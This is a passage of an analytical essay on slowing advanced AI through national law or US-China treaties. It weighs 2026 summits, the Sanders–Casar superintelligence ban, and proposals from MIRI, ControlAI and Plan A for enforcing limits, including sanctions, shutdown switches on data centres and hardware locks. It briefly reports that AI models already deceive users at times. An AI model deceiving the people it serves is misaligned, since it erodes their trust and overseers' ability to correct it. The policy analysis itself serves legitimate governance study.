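The difference between 18 and 36 months depends entirely on how much the follower relies on the leader. Kokotajlo calls much Chinese progress "parasitic" on American progress. Chinese developers can learn from public information, such as the fact that Anthropic was investing heavily in coding agents and that the investment was paying off. They can also learn from leaked methods, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies. Finally, they can use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

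He concludes that the best way to slow Chinese AI would be to slow American AI. But he offers no measurements, and he acknowledges that there is little transparency about spying.

The history of reasoning models supports both sides. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing the method behind it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and described how it had trained the model. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, which must have helped other companies decide what to research. But DeepSeek's researchers still had to find a training method that worked, and a laboratory that can do that would keep making progress if OpenAI slowed down.

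The small size of the American lead is weak evidence of copying. American companies have far more computing power, so one might expect them to be further ahead if everyone worked independently. But the lead could also be small because better methods quickly reduce the computing power anyone needs to match an existing model.

Chinese companies depend on American chip designs. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was building its own range of chips but was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This dependence could slow a follower even if it copied nothing. But an American limit on research would not take away the chips China already has.

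All this makes some dependence likely, but it doesn't show that three-quarters speed is the right figure, and the result depends heavily on that figure. If the leader runs at half speed, a follower at 95% of its old pace catches up in 20 months, while one at 60% takes seven and a half years. A government that slowed down first would need to track Chinese progress closely and be ready to reconsider.

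### The companies ask for limits

In September 2026, national law and a treaty both came up for debate within a few weeks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at his company, and Altman also scaled back development.

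Amodei's plan combines the two orders. Anthropic would act alone on some measures, such as giving outside evaluators the access its own employees have. The leading companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. Agreement with authoritarian governments would be harder, and he described three levels of it:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
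- testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". This resembles Kokotajlo's case for a partial slowdown. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

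The companies' decisions to slow down undermine the claim that going first is too risky for anyone. They are weak evidence about laws, though, because a company can reverse its own decision whenever a competitor gets too close. Both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their executives another reason to keep the companies growing. OpenAI postponed its sale while it worked on safety.

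### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the most ambitious proposal that puts national law first. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules, and require developers to submit plans before they build a model.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than most definitions do. It includes any AI that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that could easily be modified to do so. Under that wording, the permanent ban would apply to human-level AI, which Plan A would allow and even depend on. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with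 certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Models already deceive users at times, so a strict regulator might find grounds to ban some models now on sale.

A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face prison terms similar to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

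The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department to reach those agreements. But the summary does not make the American pause conditional on them, so the United States would stop before any were reached.

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to how much risk it will tolerate. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address the fear that China would catch up.

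The fear of being overtaken is a stronger objection to this bill than to Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule, because the bill would stop frontier development altogether. In the illustration, a follower at full speed overtakes a stationary leader after nine months. The Department of Homeland Security took about as long to open after George W. Bush proposed it in June 2002, and it consisted mostly of existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire specialists and write rules for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe. A president who disliked the law could rush out weak rules to end the pause, while one who liked it could take years. Slowing development instead of stopping it while the department was being set up would reduce the strategic risk.

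The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, its chief executive had called for an enforceable deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also wanted an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards.

### The United Nations and the Washington summit

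On the day the bill launched, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, but he did not ask for a halt.

Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected the idea that worries about control were a reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. His administration uses "super intelligence" simply to mean AI.

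China did not offer limits either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against dividing countries into rival technology blocs and recommended open-source models. Many smaller countries wanted more, and Aguirre (2026) notes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that twenty-two of them, led by Finland and Norway, had adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Aguirre welcomed the calls for coordination but urged every country to legislate immediately, without waiting for the others. He wants laws against the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

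Trump and Xi met in Washington that same week. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had already held a first dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The summit made the dialogue official. In the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

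Trump and Xi set no limits on training, chips or research at their summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

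These events count against waiting for a treaty over the next two years, but they do not settle which order is better, because the American government opposed both a national law and a treaty. Kokotajlo guessed in July that the United States would be the less willing side, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. He also thought Chinese leaders probably believed that time was on their side and did not take loss of control very seriously. Xi's remarks are too general to show whether those views have changed.

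### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. This improves the prospects for national legislation, but not necessarily for the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill expires with the present Congress on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It also comes from the party's progressive wing, and many other Democrats may prefer a milder bill.

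Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and only a two-thirds majority in both houses can override him. Smaller measures have a better chance. Democrats could attach a register of AI chips, protection for whistleblowers or money for verification research to a spending or defence bill that the president wants. They could also question AI executives under oath. These steps would be useful whether national law or a treaty comes first, because a treaty would need the same records and expertise.

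States can act as well. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Potential candidates for the 2028 presidential election were also publishing AI plans, but the winner won't take office until January 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028.

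Trump could still change course. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from condemning AI licensing to ordering a stop to the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards. In about a hundred war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, the players representing governments have often turned suddenly towards a global shutdown, though usually too late. A draft law or treaty would be valuable at such a moment.

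Britain leads the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that controlling AI would be central to the discussions, which would aim for a single set of global standards. The government has rejected ControlAI's bill at home, so in practice it is seeking international rules before a national ban. The G20 is a useful forum because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. Common testing standards are therefore a more realistic goal than a limit on training.

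Talks between Washington and Beijing have continued, although the United States tightened its chip restrictions in mid-November, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By his account, the two leaders agreed at the meeting that AI must not launch major military operations without human involvement. This is broader than a similar commitment that Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which concerned nuclear weapons.

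This agreement limits how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. It belongs at the first and easiest level of Amodei's scheme, while an exchange of testing methods would be a start on the second. At the same summit, Trump again opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

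Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AI will compete for their attention with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). One analyst told Ng that progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

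## States and companies that refuse to take part

Even if Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to one of these plans in Miami, they could not sign for anyone else, and either country could later break its word. The plans have to deal with four kinds of holdout:

1. a great power that never joins;
2. a smaller state that hosts banned work, perhaps for a foreign company;
3. a member that cheats or withdraws;
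4. a company or group that acts without any state's support.

A threat that works on one holdout may be useless against another. Trade sanctions can ruin a small country, but China could survive them, and they would hardly affect a criminal group.

| Plan | What a government gains by joining | What refusing or cheating would cost |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Assurance that everyone else has stopped | Not specified |
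| MIRI | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Loss of AI chips, sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack |
| ControlAI | A part in the joint laboratory | A case before the tribunal; companies can lose licences and face criminal charges |
| Plan A | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth | No new chips for outsiders; destruction of new data centres if the US or China breaks the deal |
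| Conditional treaty | Companies can keep developing models that pass inspection | A forced stop to work on a model that fails |
| Aguirre | Little to join at first, because national laws come first | Liability and licensing for companies; limits built into the chips |

### Reasons to join

PauseAI's proposal that every United Nations member sign its treaty leaves open what happens if one refuses. If the treaty took effect only after all 193 had signed, any one of them, such as North Korea, could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by only 44 named countries, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. If PauseAI's treaty took effect before all 193 had signed, its members would need rules for dealing with countries outside it. Taiwan, where almost all advanced AI chips are made, isn't a UN member, so even a treaty signed by all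 193 would leave it out.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how a treaty can get every country to join. Members stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. It still took 22 years, until 2009, for every UN member to ratify it.

MIRI's approach is similar. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could attract nearly every other state, using sanctions against reluctant ones. Members would get "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and export controls would keep AI chips and the machines that make them from non-members. The earlier treaty proposal from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* more bluntly reserves potentially dangerous chips and factories for members, while "Non-Parties are denied such access". MIRI suggests modelling Taiwan's participation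 on its existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

Plan A offers more benefits and puts less weight on whether other countries join. Astral Codex Ten describes admitting them as observers with almost no voting power as "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

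That may be true of training models, but it is not true of making chips. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. He also objects to Plan A's claim that getting the whole world to take part would be "surprisingly easy". Kokotajlo is closer to Friedman on this point than to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox summarise him as arguing that the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

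### MIRI's penalties, up to military force

MIRI has written the most explicit rules on force. Any member may take "protective actions" on credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Scher and colleagues attach several conditions:

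- The action must be "necessary and proportionate", and a last resort.
- Measures such as trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".
- The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
- It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
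- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the banned work has ended.

The exception for urgent cases could cover almost everything, because a government that wanted to skip the slower steps could nearly always argue that it had no time for them. If a company moved 10,000 H100s to a country that has not signed, the chips would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at 40% of full speed, while sanctions usually take months or years to work.

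Because the draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, a university with a million dollars to spend could in principle qualify as a target. The proportionality rule should prevent an air strike on the university, but the attacking government would decide for itself whether a strike was proportionate. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and because it works by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack.

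Members would promise not to retaliate against a protective action that meets the conditions. A country outside the agreement would have made no such promise, though it is one of the most likely targets. It would also have a legal complaint, because MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a response to an armed attack, and it is disputed whether the right covers pre-emptive strikes. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

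Governments would mostly enforce the agreement against their own companies and individuals. Each member must set penalties severe enough to deter banned research. The ban is meant to cover work split between countries, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues also think rewards could help. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, as a precedent for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement.

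Measures against states and companies that refuse to take part would not reliably stop a small group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues accept that such a project might need only a few researchers. Threatening the host country would achieve little if its government did not know about the group.

### Members that cheat or leave

Under MIRI's plan, the Executive Council can call for sanctions or recommend protective actions if it finds that a member has cheated. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it "remains subject to Protective Actions" if it tries to build superintelligence.

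These terms are much harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a country leave on three months' notice. North Korea claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one day's notice, because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal on the last day of the notice period. It tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

A government that leaves MIRI's agreement to race ahead on AI would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. Requiring it to do so might still be useful, because a refusal would warn the other members early. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options that their draft leaves out, including placing important data centres in third countries and installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

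Plan A adopts the last of these. It chooses Canada and Mongolia as hosts because they are the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention", according to a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*. Each government would lose valuable hardware if the deal collapsed, which gives both a reason to keep it. This arrangement does not address a smaller state that never signed or a company that hides chips in a warehouse.

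The rest of Plan A also depends on the penalty being believable. In one of the plan's supplements, Thomas Larsen concludes that the huge build-up of data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious worry, monitoring works and the mutual destruction is reliable. Davidson's doubt that either side would carry out the destruction therefore also counts against the build-up.

An open breakdown is a bigger danger than secret cheating, by the project's estimates. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, one of Plan A's authors gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The estimated chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then is roughly even.

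A reader of the AI Futures Project objects that even a failed covert project would benefit China, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit whether or not it cheated, and could lose it by getting caught. The American slowdown is therefore a reason for China to sign, perhaps in bad faith, but not to run a covert project.

### Terms that both Washington and Beijing could accept

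All these penalties depend on the United States and China having already joined. The most serious objection to a deal between them is that Washington would reject terms acceptable to Beijing, because China wants to catch up and the United States wants to stay ahead.

Yishan, one of two critics Mowshowitz discusses, thinks China might accept equality in AI but never an agreement that makes American superiority permanent. If Yishan is right, Mowshowitz thinks there are probably no terms both countries would sign, at least if Washington had to concede equality at the outset. Even a very wise American government would need a lot in return for that concession.

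He replies that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until they were signed. Very capable AI would create so much wealth and danger that both countries could gain a great deal from an agreement, and large gains make compromise easier. Plan A also tries to balance other things, such as each country's share of the world's robots.

How good this reply is depends on how much the leading country fears AI. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a tie at 60, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. All these numbers are invented. If *w* is its chance of winning and *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, then

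value of racing = (1 − *c*) × (100*w* + 20(1 − *w*))

A deal that produces a tie, with Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe, is worth 0.85 × 60 = 51.

| Government's chance of winning the race | Value of racing if catastrophe were impossible | Risk of catastrophe above which the deal is better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 39% |
| 50% | 60 | 15% |
| 20% | 36 | Any risk |

A government that expects to win would prefer the deal only if it were very afraid of AI, while one that expects to lose would sign without that fear. If neither knows who is ahead, both might sign at a level of risk that many experts already accept. On these assumptions, the best time for a deal is when the American lead is small or uncertain.

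The illustration makes the deal look better than it may be, because a tie could be worth less to China than to America. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposes military research and limits the Party's power. If these concerns cut the value of a tie from 60 to 40, even a government with a 20% chance of winning would refuse the deal unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 6%.

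China may also not expect to lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months, and lists batteries, drones, electricity and industrial robots among the many fields in which China is ahead. One of Plan A's authors replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. That is true, but China would then have less reason to want one. Only a shared fear of AI can overcome reluctance on both sides.

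The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that worries about a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. Those worries led to a channel for reporting incidents, but not to limits on development.

### A coalition without the superpowers

If the United States and China both refuse to take part, other countries could try to stop them. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from ControlAI and the AI safety company Conjecture, describes an agreement that could start without either superpower. Middle powers are countries that cannot seriously compete in the AI race and cannot on their own make a superpower stop.

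The case for acting together comes from an earlier paper, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*. It argues that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest, and their lead will grow until nobody can resist them. A middle power could then ally itself with a superpower, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager", but it would have to hope that the superpower both keeps control of its AI and chooses to respect its ally's independence. The proposal concludes that most middle powers would do better to deter the development of superintelligence collectively.

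Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the coalition's plan depends on middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure belonging to the United States, a former ally. He calls the paper proposing the plan admirably honest about what success would take, but sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because AI is too important strategically and defying foreign pressure would be an easy political win at home.

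Middle powers could take the gentler step of restricting the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling and servicing its machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. An embargo would limit how many chips companies could add to American data centres, but it would not affect the chips already there. The United States could retaliate, since ASML depends on American parts and most of these countries depend on American protection. The coalition would have to stay united under that pressure, and any member that abandoned the embargo could expect a reward from Washington.

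*Tom Davidson's Shortform* also suggests that middle powers should be able to destroy American data centres, though it would have them use the threat to make sure that the United States keeps sharing its AI with them. Davidson would also have them build factories and robots, which become more valuable as AI improves, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have. His plan requires less of the United States than a halt does, so it is easier to imagine the country agreeing to it, but the AI race would continue.

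The 22 countries that called at the UN for human control of AI might be a starting point for a coalition. But they gave up nothing by signing a declaration, and they could lose their main ally by threatening American data centres. I think a coalition is more likely to succeed if it bargains as a bloc over chips and offers to help verify a deal than if it threatens sabotage.

### Does the threat of force keep the peace?

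Supporters of an explicit threat of attack argue that without one, a halt would reward whoever ignored it. Scher and colleagues are thinking particularly of leaders who wrongly believe that a hastily built superintelligence would help them. Such leaders would not stop out of fear of their own AI, but the threat of an attack might deter them. MIRI also thinks writing the threat down is safer, because everyone then knows what would provoke an attack and what would end it.

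A country close to building superintelligence may face the threat of attack with or without a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival approaches superintelligence, and would therefore attack its data centres with malware or even bomb them and their power supplies. If the argument is right, a treaty could reduce the danger of war by giving governments inspections and sanctions to try first.

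The case against using force is that governments would be acting on evidence that experts interpret differently. A country that expects an attack also has reasons to hide its data centres, bury them or defend them with missiles, which would make inspections harder and would itself look suspicious. A rival might use AI as an excuse for a war it wanted anyway. MIRI's draft forbids this, but nobody could enforce the rule against a great power.

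The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best available evidence of how holdouts behave. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, cheated and left. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

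Four countries have built their first nuclear weapon since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, about one every fourteen years. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, but it would be alarming for superintelligence, where even one failure would be too many. A footnote in MIRI's draft describes a single superintelligence built by an outsider as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". At the nuclear rate, a twenty-year halt would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing without a breakout. AI chips come from fewer places than uranium does, which should improve the odds, but getting enough chips would gradually become less of an obstacle as training methods improved.

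Sanctions on countries that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty often didn't last. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted the two countries' help after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian technology, although it had never joined the treaty. A sufficiently important country could reasonably expect to be forgiven for staying out of an AI agreement.

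Pressure worked better on countries that depended on the United States. South Korea gave up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and Taiwan did so in the 1980s, when the United States made clear that it might withdraw its support. This supports MIRI's expectation that an American and Chinese coalition could get most smaller states to join without using force.

The record of military force is mixed:

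- Israel's 1981 attack destroyed Iraq's reactor, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme.
- Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not strike back.
- In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

None of these countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963 American officials asked Moscow about joint action to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. The Soviets were not interested, and China tested one the following year. In 1994 Bill Clinton's government considered bombing North Korea's reactor, but it feared a war that could devastate South Korea and negotiated instead. No government has used force to take away another's nuclear weapons.

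The threat of force is most believable against a smaller state hosting banned work, where it would probably make a halt more stable. It is much less believable against the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, and attacking either could start a nuclear war.

A reversible penalty between those two would be better. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop new AI chips from working unless several countries kept renewing their approval. If China suspected an American violation, it could let its approval lapse and restore it once inspectors had an answer, whereas it could not undo the bombing of a data centre. Either government could abuse such a lock, and each would have to trust that the other's domestically made chips contained one. But a mistake would interrupt computing for days rather than kill people, so governments could act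 on weaker evidence.
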